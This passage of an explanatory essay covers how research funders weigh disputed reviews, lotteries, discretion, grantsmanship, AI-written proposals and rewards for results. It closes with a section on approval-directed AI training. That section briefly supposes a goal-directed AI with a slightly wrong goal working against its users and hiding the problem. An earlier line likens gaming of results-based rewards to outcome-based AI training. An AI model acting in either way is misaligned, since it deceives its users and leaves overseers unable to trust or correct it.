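| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement (variance) | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those chosen because they had a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The lone-supporter rule did about as well as a lottery. Wang treated differences of less than five points as unimportant, a margin set after seeing preliminary results. By that standard, the rule and the lottery were equivalent when there were 686 extra places, but with half as many, the result was too uncertain to show whether they were equivalent.

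The rule based on the highest single score did well mainly because papers with one very high score also tend to have a high average. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the rule's advantage disappeared. Another comparison paired papers from the same year with the same average and the same number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had any score high enough for acceptance. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a score finished only 0.17 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

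These results are limited evidence about proposal B, because it has a lone critic rather than a lone supporter. Wang's lone-supporter rule favours papers with a large gap between their two highest scores, such as 8, 4 and 4. B's two highest scores are both 9, so it would do badly under that rule. Ranking papers by variance favours both patterns, and it beat the lone-supporter rule by 3.0 points. A lone critic may therefore be a better sign than a lone supporter, but Wang did not test lone critics separately, and variance had no clear advantage over a lottery.

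Wang found citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. The average-score rule stayed ahead under three assumptions about the missing papers, but the missing data could still hide a difference between the lone-supporter rule and the lottery.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to grants. ICLR's reviewers judged papers whose experiments were mostly finished, so they could see whether the method had worked. A grant reviewer who supports an untested idea has to predict whether it will work. ICLR's reviewers also had no tickets to use. Some of Wang's lone supporters may have been lenient, but a lenient reviewer with one real ticket would still have to choose which proposal to use it on. Reviewers with real tickets might also know things that their scores don't reflect.

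The study measures average citation percentiles, which are poor at detecting the rare, very large successes that supporters of golden tickets hope for. Suppose a rule replaced one in every hundred selected papers, an ordinary paper at the 50th percentile, with the most important paper of its year. The average would rise by only half a point, well within the study's margin of error, even though that one paper might be worth more than all the others. Wang acknowledges that the results do not show how the rules perform at this extreme.

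So a funder that just wants more good work from its rejected proposals should start with those that have the highest average scores, at least until someone shows that tickets do better. No one has yet tested whether tickets help find breakthroughs.

### Partial lotteries

If scores near the funding line are mostly noise, a funder can draw lots among those proposals instead of ranking them. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and some funders also approve the very best ones directly. The rest go into a draw.

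The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one of its grant programs as a lottery among applications that reviewers have judged good enough. According to Wang, applicants favored the lottery by about two to one. The Austrian Science Fund has run a similar program for high-risk research, called 1000 Ideas, since 2019. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* explains that the fund's scientific board screens anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a partly random draw settles the awards. The fund also tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure.

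Heyard and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model of Swiss National Science Foundation scores to estimate how uncertain each proposal's rank was. Near the funding line, the uncertainty was too large to justify a sharp cutoff, so they used the estimates to define a band of proposals that would enter a random draw. Even the top of a ranking may be unstable when there are few reviewers. Wang cites an earlier study in which the best-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers had read it.

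A lottery helps disputed proposals only if they are entered in it. If A and B both fall inside the band, they have the same chance, and B's low score no longer counts against it. But B is left out if the jury admits only proposals that every member finds acceptable.

A lottery among proposals in a narrow band of scores should choose projects almost as well as the scores would, because NIH scores a few points apart barely predict which project will be cited more. A lottery over a wider band would do worse. In Wang's study, choosing by average score clearly beat a lottery over all rejected papers, including those that a funder would screen out.

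The evidence for lotteries is mainly about fairness and acceptability. Surveyed scientists reject purely random funding but accept a lottery after peer review. A lottery removes some of the reviewers' bias along with some of their knowledge, so it improves the results only if the bias hurt them more than the knowledge helped.

### Program managers with discretion

A funder can also let one person decide. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds new energy technology, asks outside reviewers for scores and comments but leaves the choice to its program directors. A director can ignore the average score, read why a reviewer objected and choose projects that complement one another.

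Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied these choices and found that directors tended to favor proposals with more disagreement among reviewers and proposals that reviewers called creative. The resulting projects showed no significant loss in short-term performance.

This study comes closest to a real test of funding disputed proposals, because directors with actual budgets made the decisions and the projects' outcomes were measured. It found no significant loss, but that does not mean there was a gain. Short-term measures could miss both later breakthroughs and later failures. The study also did not compare the directors' choices with what the same money would have achieved under another rule, such as funding the proposals with the highest average scores.

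How well discretion works also depends on the director. A good director can tell an informed objection from a careless one, but others may favor allies or follow fashion. Without a fixed rule, it is harder for rejected applicants to show that anything went wrong. NIH's move away from paylines gives its institutes more discretion.

### When disagreement means something

If reviewers differ only through random errors that follow a bell curve and have the same typical size, the average contains everything we can learn from the scores about their shared judgment. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 are then equivalent to scores of 9, 9 and 3. Picking the proposal with the highest single score would often favor the one with the luckiest error. Wang's matched pairs fit this description well.

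Disagreement between reviewers is informative when they know different things, or when they agree about the facts but differ on whether a small chance of a large success is worth taking. Proposal B's score of 2 might come from the only reviewer who has tried the method and seen it fail, or from someone who misread the proposal. A formula that uses only the scores treats both cases the same, but a program director who reads the reviews may be able to tell them apart.

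Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement alone identifies valuable work. Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no link between disagreement and later citations in 227 funded applications, but the most disputed proposals had probably been rejected. Xie and colleagues (2024) found a positive link at ICLR, including among rejected papers. In Wang's data, choosing the most disputed papers beat a lottery in five of the seven years and did worse in two, but the difference was clearly nonzero in only one year. Disagreement was also not a sign of novelty in the journal reviews described earlier.

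A funder can ask new reviewers to score a proposal to find out whether a split comes from the proposal or from who happened to read it. If three more people gave B scores of 8, 8 and 8, the 2 would look like an accident, and the average of all six scores would be 7.3, ahead of A. If they gave it 9, 9 and 3, the disagreement would probably be real. The average would be 6.8, still behind A, and the funder would have to decide whether the enthusiasts' case was strong enough to justify the risk of funding B.

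## How applicants adapt to what reviewers accept

A funder can choose only among the proposals that scientists send, whatever rule it uses to combine scores. Scientists decide what to send partly by guessing what will pass, much as an AI system trained on approval would learn which plans get high ratings. Review therefore affects which plans are proposed as well as which are chosen. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that this can happen even if no reviewer is biased against risk, as long as applicants believe reviewers are.

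A small penalty for bold proposals can have a large effect on what applicants submit. Suppose a scientist has time to write one application this year and has two ideas. She thinks the safe one has a 22% chance of funding and the bold one an 18% chance. If she values the two grants equally, she will submit the safe one. If a hundred colleagues face the same choice and reason the same way, the panel will receive only safe proposals, even though bold ones would have been funded nearly as often. In practice, some scientists care enough about a bold idea to accept worse odds, so the effect is less extreme.

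Scientists also have more to lose than funders do. A scientist who loses her only grant may have to lay off staff or close her laboratory. In an economic model by Gross and Bergstrom (2024), rewarding results encourages hard work but makes risky projects less attractive if the funder can't tell an unlucky scientist from an idle one. For both reasons, some of the caution in proposals may have little to do with reviewers' tastes.

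### What scientists say they do

*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (Meirmans, 2024) analyzes group sessions with 53 researchers in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Participants were asked how competitive funding affects science, "in good or bad ways", and typed their answers anonymously. All 11 groups commented on its effects on novelty and risk, mostly negatively. Researchers described staying in areas where they already had publications, using successful applications as templates and planning for "short term deliverables" because grants last only a few years. Some complained that competition encourages scientists to overpromise. One said that colleagues may write large proposals mainly for the income and spend a small part of it on the basic research they care about.

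About 20–30% of applications succeeded in the Netherlands and 50–60% in Switzerland. The Swiss researchers were generally happier with their system, but researchers in both countries complained about having to play it safe, so a higher success rate doesn't seem to remove the problem. Participants also found writing applications useful because it made them think through their methods and next steps. The sample was small, and Meirmans recruited some participants through personal networks.

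In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022) interviewed ten biomedical researchers at the University of Copenhagen and found that the pressure to adapt varied widely among them. They also cite earlier work on scientists who approach several funders with different preferences, so an idea that one funder never sees may still get money from another.

### Proposing finished work

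Applicants can make a plan look safer by adding preliminary data, early results suggesting that the plan will work. NIH advises applicants to consider whether their preliminary data will convince reviewers that success is likely. It doesn't require such data for its exploratory R21 grants. But according to an NIH webpage quoted by the Good Science Project, a US group that campaigns to change science funding, most R21 applicants include them, and those who do are typically more successful. Better-prepared applicants may be more likely to have data, so the data may not explain all of that advantage.

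Some applicants go further and propose work they have largely done. Azoulay and colleagues write that it is not unusual for an NIH applicant to have completed, but not published, two of the three aims in a typical application. One of Meirmans's Dutch participants said that an applicant needs to have "2/3 of the paper already written". The Good Science Project describes how a laboratory can repeat this by running some experiments and presenting the successful ones as preliminary data for a new proposal. When the grant arrives, the laboratory reports the expected success and spends the money on experiments for the next application.

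As early as 1978, an NIH report noted that applicants had sometimes presented work as a future plan when they had already done much of it. NIH says that by law it can't pay for completed research, though an applicant who spends the grant on new experiments could argue that it isn't paying for the completed ones.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common this is. The Good Science Project collected its testimony to argue for reform, and scientists who find the system reasonable have less reason to talk about it. For *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (2023), Conix, De Peuter and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at the main research funder in Flanders, Belgium. Of the 496 people who answered as both applicants and reviewers, more than 60% said they regularly engaged in at least one questionable practice. The paper gives requesting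 money for partly finished work as an example, but the total also covers other practices, such as citing likely reviewers to improve one's chances.

When applicants propose work they have already finished, the panel is partly judging research after it is done. Azoulay and colleagues compare the resulting grants to prizes, because the panel rewards a completed investigation and the winner uses the money for something else. Safe proposals therefore don't prove that scientists avoid risky research. Suppose a laboratory uses spare money to try ten ideas, each with a 10% chance of working. On average one will work, and the laboratory can propose that one. The panel sees a project that is almost certain to succeed, although the laboratory took a lot of risk to find it.

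This works only for laboratories that already have spare money and for ideas cheap enough to test with it. Azoulay and colleagues worry that the practice shuts out newcomers. The average time between a scientist's doctorate and first R01 grant rose from 7.25 years in 1965 to 12.8 in 2005, though longer training could also explain part of the increase.

### The Fast Grants survey

The best-known figure on what scientists would do with more freedom comes from a survey of Fast Grants recipients. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for urgent COVID-19 research. Their article about the program, written with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), reports that 78% of the recipients they surveyed would change their research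 program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

In answer to more specific questions, 81% of respondents said their research would become more ambitious and 62% said they would work outside their usual field, but only 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The last figure is the most relevant to whether review discourages risky ideas.

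The sample was also unusual. According to RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021), only lead investigators already working on COVID-19 could apply. Fast Grants received about 4,000 applications within a week and made just over 260 grants in 2020, many of them to people at top-20 institutions. The survey left out everyone it rejected. The respondents had turned to a new funder during an emergency, so they may have had more untried ideas than most scientists and more reason to be frustrated with their usual funders. We therefore can't infer from the 78% how scientists in general would answer.

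The survey question covered more than peer review. A scientist might want to change her program because a grant restricts what she can buy or which disease she can study. She might also overestimate how much she would change. The survey shows that many successful scientists felt constrained, but it can't show how much of that came from having to get a plan approved.

### When the rules change

Economists tested the effect of funding rules more directly by asking US research professors how they would change their work with a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Only tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks. Professors said they would use larger grants to expand existing projects and smaller ones to start new projects. Because the grant's terms were random, differences between the professors can't easily explain these results. But the experiment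 didn't test what would happen if the funder changed how it judged plans.

Researchers told evaluators of 1000 Ideas, the Austrian Science Fund's partial lottery for high-risk research, that they felt freer to propose speculative ideas there and had less need to "de-risk" them on paper, the Research on Research Institute reports. Most applicants thought their project might well not work as planned, and about a quarter of the winners later said they had missed their original objectives. Citation results also varied more among the funded projects than among the fund's conventional grants.

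This is good evidence that a funder's rules affect which proposals it receives. It is weaker evidence that the rules change what scientists want to study, because the program may have attracted bold ideas that scientists already had. The grants are also small, at €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, so we can learn little from them about whether scientists would commit a whole laboratory to a project that is unlikely to succeed.

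### Promotional language

Applicants can also keep the same research and change how they describe it. Azoulay and colleagues use the term "grantsmanship" for the skill of writing applications that appeal to panels, and note that consultants, seminars and blogs now teach it. One technique is promotional language, such as calling a project "groundbreaking" or "unprecedented". *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) cites earlier work that found that such language was positively associated with funding success.

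Promotional words may persuade reviewers. But scientists with better ideas may also describe them more confidently, and experienced applicants may both write this way and have stronger records. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give reviewers the same project in different wording. If the words themselves help, applicants have a reason to copy them, and reviewers will find it harder to tell whether an idea is strong or just well described.

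### Proposals written with language models

Language models make polished writing easy to produce. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that these models tend to overuse. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the frequency of these terms rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder. By 2026 it had fallen from its peak at NSF and the UK funder but was still rising at NIH. The fall may not mean that applicants use AI less, since newer models may favor different words and writers may remove the telltale ones.

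To find out which proposals win, researchers also need the rejected ones. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large US universities, including rejected ones. They also studied the abstracts of 131,000 NSF and NIH awards. They estimated AI use by comparing the word frequencies in each abstract with those in abstracts from 2021 and in the same 2021 abstracts after a language model had rewritten them. Among grants from 2023 onward, many abstracts showed almost no AI use, while a second group had estimates clustered around 10–15% of sentences.

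Qian and colleagues then measured how far each abstract was in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared proposals from the same investigator to avoid comparing different kinds of scientists. They report the difference between low AI use (the 25th percentile) and high AI use (the 75th percentile).

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards, in percentile points | about 5 lower | about 4 lower |
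| Chance of funding | no clear difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications | no clear difference | about 5% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Submitted proposals with more AI use were also more similar to recently funded work at both agencies. To test whether AI had just made everyone's writing sound alike, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were, on average, almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the proposed research itself was more similar to funded work.

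Scientists may use AI more when they are writing up a routine project, so these results don't show that AI made the research less original, despite the Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Qian and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe their results as correlations. Their main measure also ranks abstracts against others from the same year, so it can't show whether the whole pool has become narrower.

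The results also don't show that proposals won because they resembled earlier grants. AI use was associated with greater similarity at both agencies, but with more funding only at NIH. Clearer writing could explain the NIH advantage, or reviewers there may have a stronger preference for familiar projects. The publication counts cover only the first year or two after an award, which is too early to judge whether the projects will lead to major discoveries.

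NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own original work.

### The ideas nobody submits

Data on rejected proposals are rare, and the Good Science Project argues that agencies should let researchers study them. But even complete records would leave out ideas that scientists dropped before writing an application.

Those missing ideas can hide a penalty. Suppose a panel funds every proposal that scores at least 8 out of 10 but takes one point off anything bold. A hundred scientists have bold ideas, of which 20 deserve a 9 and 80 deserve an 8. If the scientists know about the penalty, only the 20 whose ideas deserve a 9 will apply. All of them will score an 8 and win funding, so someone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the panel welcomes bold work. A researcher who could measure the proposals' true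 quality would detect the one-point penalty, but would still miss the 80 good projects that it kept out.

The penalties on novelty and risk that researchers have measured may therefore understate how conservative the whole system is. They may also overstate it. If overconfident scientists are the ones who ignore the odds, the bold proposals that reach a panel may be worse than the ones never submitted, and reviewers will have good reason to score them low. Some unsubmitted ideas are also poor, and dropping them early saves time. Self-censorship makes funding more conservative only when the missing ideas are worth at least as much, on average, as the ones that replace them.

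To measure part of this effect, a funder could tell a random half of its potential applicants that reviewers will not mark down a project for being likely to fail, keep that promise, and compare the proposals the two halves submit.

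## Funding and rewarding results instead of plans

A funder can pay for finished work, or support a scientist for several years and judge the results at the end. Neither method requires a plan, so scientists have no reason to write a safe one. But somebody still has to pay for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

| Arrangement | Who pays meanwhile | Who bears most of the risk | What the judges assess |
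|---|---|---|---|
| Long award to a person | The funder | The funder until the review, then the scientist | Several years of the scientist's work |
| Prize | Competitors and their backers | Competitors and their backers | Whether someone has met a target or made an important discovery |
| National research assessment | Universities, from money they already have | Universities | The quality of past research and its effects |
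| Retroactive funding | The people doing the project, or their investors | The same people | How useful the project has been so far |

Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison worked on the problem for decades. The board in charge of the prize began giving him money in 1737 to keep going, so even this prize depended partly on money paid in advance. His successful watch had its first sea trial in 1761, but the board suspected that the watch's accuracy had been luck and wanted another trial. Harrison received his last payment from Parliament in 1773, when he was 80.

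National assessments solve the problem of advance money by basing funding for future work on past results. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework of 2021, expert panels graded research that universities had published since 2014. Publications counted for 60% of the grade, effects outside academia for 25% and the research environment for 15%. Public funding bodies use the grades to distribute about £2 billion a year, which universities can largely spend as they choose. The funding bodies don't have to approve plans, but each university still has to decide which of its researchers to support. A new department also has few past results to submit.

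Retroactive funding pays for public goods, such as free software, after they have proved useful. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, held its first round in 2021 and divided $1 million among 58 projects. Supporters of retroactive funding argue that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. They also hope investors will support promising projects early in return for a share of the later payment. Those investors would have to judge plans in advance, as a grant panel does, but with their own money at stake.

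A team that takes that risk needs a large reward. Suppose a project costs $100,000, has a 10% chance of success and takes ten years to earn a prize. The prize must be worth at least $1 million for the team to break even on average. If the team borrows the money at 8% interest, the debt grows to about $216,000, and the prize has to be about $2.2 million. A team that can't borrow the money can't compete, however good its idea is.

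### Why early failure may deserve a reward

With a long award, the funder pays from the start, so scientists don't need savings or investors. But a scientist with guaranteed money might do little work, while one who must show results quickly might stick to familiar methods. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) used a mathematical model to work out how to pay someone so that they work hard and try new methods.

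The model has two periods. In each, a worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or explore a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The new method is less likely to work at first, but after one success it is more likely to work than the conventional one. The employer sees successes and failures but not which option the worker chose.

Suppose a scientist's conventional method succeeds 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails. Using the conventional method twice produces 1.2 successes on average. A scientist who tries the new method first, and returns to the old one if it fails, can expect

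0.45 + 0.45 + (0.55 × 0.6) = 1.23 successes.

Exploring is slightly better. But if the funder drops everyone who fails in the first period, the conventional method produces 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96 successes on average and the new one only 0.90. A scientist who wants as many successes as possible will then choose the conventional method.

Manso derived the cheapest contract that would make the worker explore. It pays nothing for success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to succeed then. It pays for success in the second period, even after an early failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

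Sometimes the contract also pays for early failure. In the example, scientists who explore fail in the first period 55% of the time, compared with 40% for those who use the conventional method, so exploring makes early failure 1.375 times as likely. It makes two successes in a row only 1.25 times as likely (45% against 36%). Early failure is therefore stronger evidence that the scientist explored, and paying for it can be the cheaper way to encourage exploration if the new method takes enough extra effort. Paying only for failure would attract people who do nothing, so the contract must also include a large reward for succeeding twice.

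These payments work only if the employer commits to them in advance. A series of short contracts costs more, and it won't make the worker explore if exploring takes much more effort than conventional work. Workers who explore also need prompt feedback so that they can abandon a bad method. The threat of dismissal can help or hurt, because it discourages both shirking and exploring. For conventional work, ordinary performance pay and short contracts are enough.

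In Gross and Bergstrom's model, hard work and risk-taking conflict. Manso's contract eases this conflict by delaying the reward until the scientist has had time to recover from a failure. NIH renewals don't give scientists this protection, since panels that saw results still penalised risk.

A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) supports the opposite conclusion. According to the blog Nintil, a funder in the model gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. But the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. If scientists expect early cancellation, they may never propose the projects that take longest to show promise.

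### Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the predicted effect among scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization that supports biomedical research. HHMI chose people instead of projects and let them change direction. Most first appointments lasted five years, and if HHMI did not renew an appointment, it funded the scientist for two more years.

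The first review was lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments then, compared with 28% at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that a stronger publication record improved an investigator's chance of renewal at the second review but not at the first. These reviews resemble Manso's contract, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but still relied on other funders, especially NIH. The HHMI investigators were already ahead, having published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

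To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as publications, NIH funding and career stage. They removed scientists with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. The table shows the estimated effect of an appointment with and without these weights.

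| Papers published | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% by citations | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% by citations | +44% | +97% |

The researchers prefer the weighted estimates, which suggest that HHMI nearly doubled the number of top papers. But the effect could be much smaller or larger, since the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 215% for the increase in papers in the top 1%.

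HHMI investigators also had about 35% more "flops", which the researchers defined as papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The researchers argue that talent alone would not explain this, since a rising star should not start to fail more often. But HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind, which weakens this evidence. If a scientist publishes 39% more papers and the same share are flops, the number of flops also rises by 39%.

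The change in HHMI investigators' research topics is more direct evidence of exploration. After their appointments, the topics of their papers overlapped about 10% less with their earlier work than the prize winners' topics did with theirs. Their papers also drew citations from a wider range of journals.

HHMI investigators could still apply to NIH, and their applications got worse scores than those of the prize winners. NIH panels may have disliked the investigators' more adventurous projects. Another reason, the researchers suggest, may be that scientists with secure HHMI money put less effort into their NIH applications.

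The two groups had about the same output as each other for three years after the appointments. HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that reviewed the program after three would have found no benefit.

### How well the groups matched

HHMI's expert reviewers studied each finalist's work and plans in depth and may have noticed promise that publication counts don't capture. The statistical model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was chosen. Azoulay and colleagues accept that HHMI's judges might have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do exceptional work anyway.

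Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent returns are skilled, while others were lucky. If HHMI's judges could tell skill from luck but the statistical model did not capture the distinction, some of the matched prize winners would have been the lucky ones. Their output would later have fallen back toward normal, and HHMI would have seemed to cause the resulting gap between the two groups.

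Nintil therefore trusts the smaller, unweighted estimate more. Azoulay and colleagues trust it less because HHMI investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointments, so the two groups' productivity may already have been following different trends. The weights should correct for this, but only to the extent that the recorded data reflect the difference. Unrecorded differences between the groups could bias either estimate.

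Even if the appointments caused the whole gain, tolerance for failure may not have been the reason. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, expert advice and prestige. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They cite evidence that the prestige of an appointment had little effect on citations, but their comparison can't separate the effects of money, advice and freedom.

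The contrast with NIH is also smaller now. The study describes the typical R01 as lasting three years, but Nintil points out that fewer than 10% now run for three years or less. And HHMI chose from a small elite, so a funder that gave thousands of ordinary scientists the same freedom might get a different result.

NIH has tried something similar with its Director's Pioneer Award, which funds scientists for up to five years based on their record and a fairly short research plan. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. Experts rated the winners' most notable papers almost as highly as those of HHMI investigators, and above those of award finalists and similar R01 holders. But for the same money, NIH could have funded enough R01 grants to produce about twice as many papers and more total citations.

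Long awards may therefore work well for producing a few outstanding papers but poorly for producing many useful ones. The Pioneer winners were also not chosen at random. Azoulay and colleagues proposed in their 2012 essay that NIH test such reforms by introducing them in randomly chosen study sections, then comparing the later work of scientists funded under the new and old rules.

### Luck, gaming and credit

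A funder that judges results has to decide how much to infer about the scientist from each one. Suppose half of all risky projects are well designed and have a 30% chance of success, and the other half are poorly designed and have a 10% chance. If a project succeeds, the chance that it was well designed rises from 50% to 75%. If it fails, that chance falls only to 44%, because most well-designed projects fail too. A funder should therefore learn much more from a success than from a failure, and withdrawing support after one failed project would often punish a scientist for bad luck.

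Several projects give better evidence than one, which favors long awards. But scientists rewarded for results may choose work that is easy to count. Manso cites a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) in which paying more for one task draws effort away from others. If a funder counts papers, scientists have a reason to split one useful paper into three and spend less time sharing data or checking old results.

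HHMI limited this temptation by asking investigators to submit only their five most notable papers at renewal. They published 29 papers on average in the first five years, so a few more minor papers would not have helped. Universities have improved their results in national assessments in other ways, such as hiring productive researchers shortly before the deadline. Outcome-based reward in AI, a training signal computed from the results of a system's actions, raises similar problems.

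Rewarding results also raises disputes over credit. The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine can go to at most three people, even if dozens contributed to a discovery. Capecchi shared his with Oliver Smithies and Martin Evans, 27 years after he proposed the project to NIH. Retroactive funding of software has the same difficulty, since a popular program may depend on many small pieces of code its users have never heard of. A grant panel avoids most of these disputes because it funds a named team before there is any credit to divide.

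### Judging a decision by its outcome

People also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this with 20 undergraduates. One case described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused him pain and forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

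The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had made the same decision with the same information in both cases.

Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time, higher after a failure 9% of the time, and equally the rest of the time. Each student saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the difference smaller.

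*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. It found the bias again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm a related earlier finding that chance outcomes change how ethical people think a decision was.

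Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, the outcome can reveal something about what the decision maker knew. Capecchi had evidence that his reviewers lacked, so his success was a reason to think better of his original judgment. In the experiment, though, the students knew all the relevant probabilities, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death.

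This bias matters little for a prize that only pays for an achievement, but it matters a great deal when a funder uses results to decide whom to trust with more money. Scientists who expect a risky project to look foolish if it fails have a reason to avoid it, even if the funder has promised to tolerate failure. One remedy is to record the odds of success at the start and ask reviewers to judge the decision before they learn the outcome, though this brings back some of the advance review that the funder wanted to avoid.

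### When harm cannot be undone

Most failed research projects waste money and time, and a funder can recover from that by choosing better next time. Waiting for results is much less attractive when a project could release a dangerous virus or permanently damage an ecosystem, because the funder would learn of its mistake only when it was too late to prevent the harm.

Suppose a funder considers 100 projects, of which 99 are harmless and worth 10 each, and one would cause harm of 5,000. Funding all of them gives a total of 990 − 5,000 = −4,010. Now suppose reviewers check the plans first. They wrongly refuse 30% of the harmless projects but have a 90% chance of stopping the harmful one, so the expected total rises to 693 − 500 = 193. If the harmful project would cause harm of only 50, the same review would lower the expected total from 940 to 688.

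A review that blocks many good projects can therefore be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough and the reviewers can recognize the danger. If they had only a 50% chance of stopping the harmful project in the first example, the expected total would be −1,807, and the funder would do better to refuse all 100 projects.

Governments face a similar choice with dangerous activities. They can set safety rules in advance, or make people pay afterward for any harm they cause, which is called liability. Liability can prevent harm too, because people who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to be careful. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach is better.

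Liability often works better than regulation when knowledge matters, because a company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them, and can choose sensible precautions if it expects to pay for the harm. Rules work better when the company could not afford to pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't prove who harmed them. Liability can also cost less to administer, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while regulators may have to inspect everyone, although lawsuits can be expensive too.

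A laboratory with $2 million in assets might have a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage. A safety system that removes the risk costs $300,000, which is far less than the expected damage of $1 million. But the laboratory can't lose more than its $2 million, so its own expected loss is only $20,000. Liability therefore gives it little reason to buy the system, but a rule could require it to.

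Neither approach is always better. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that rules can fail because regulators lack information, and liability can fail because people may not pay in full for the harm they cause. Using both is generally better than using either alone. In an earlier version of the first paper, he also argued that governments should directly restrict activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

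A research funder could apply Shavell's reasoning about accidents to decide what to judge before the research and what to judge after. Scientists often know more than reviewers about whether an unusual idea might work, which is a reason to judge its scientific value afterward. But it makes sense to check for serious danger beforehand, because scientists usually can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A funder could give a scientist five years to pursue any question she likes and still require approval for each experiment that might create a more dangerous virus.

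## Approval as a training signal for AI

In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI, a system called the agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them. Training makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. The reward can depend on the results of an action or on an overseer's approval of it.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an agent that would estimate how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. He called this approval-directed behavior. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, whether or not anyone would approve.

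In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win. An approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer thinks is best, so it will pass up a winning move if the overseer would not see the point of it. Christiano accepted that the agent's decisions could be only as good as the weaker of the agent and the overseer, but he hoped its mistakes would be less dangerous. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent will just act carelessly, and the overseer can notice and correct it. Christiano also expected overseers to improve along with the agents.

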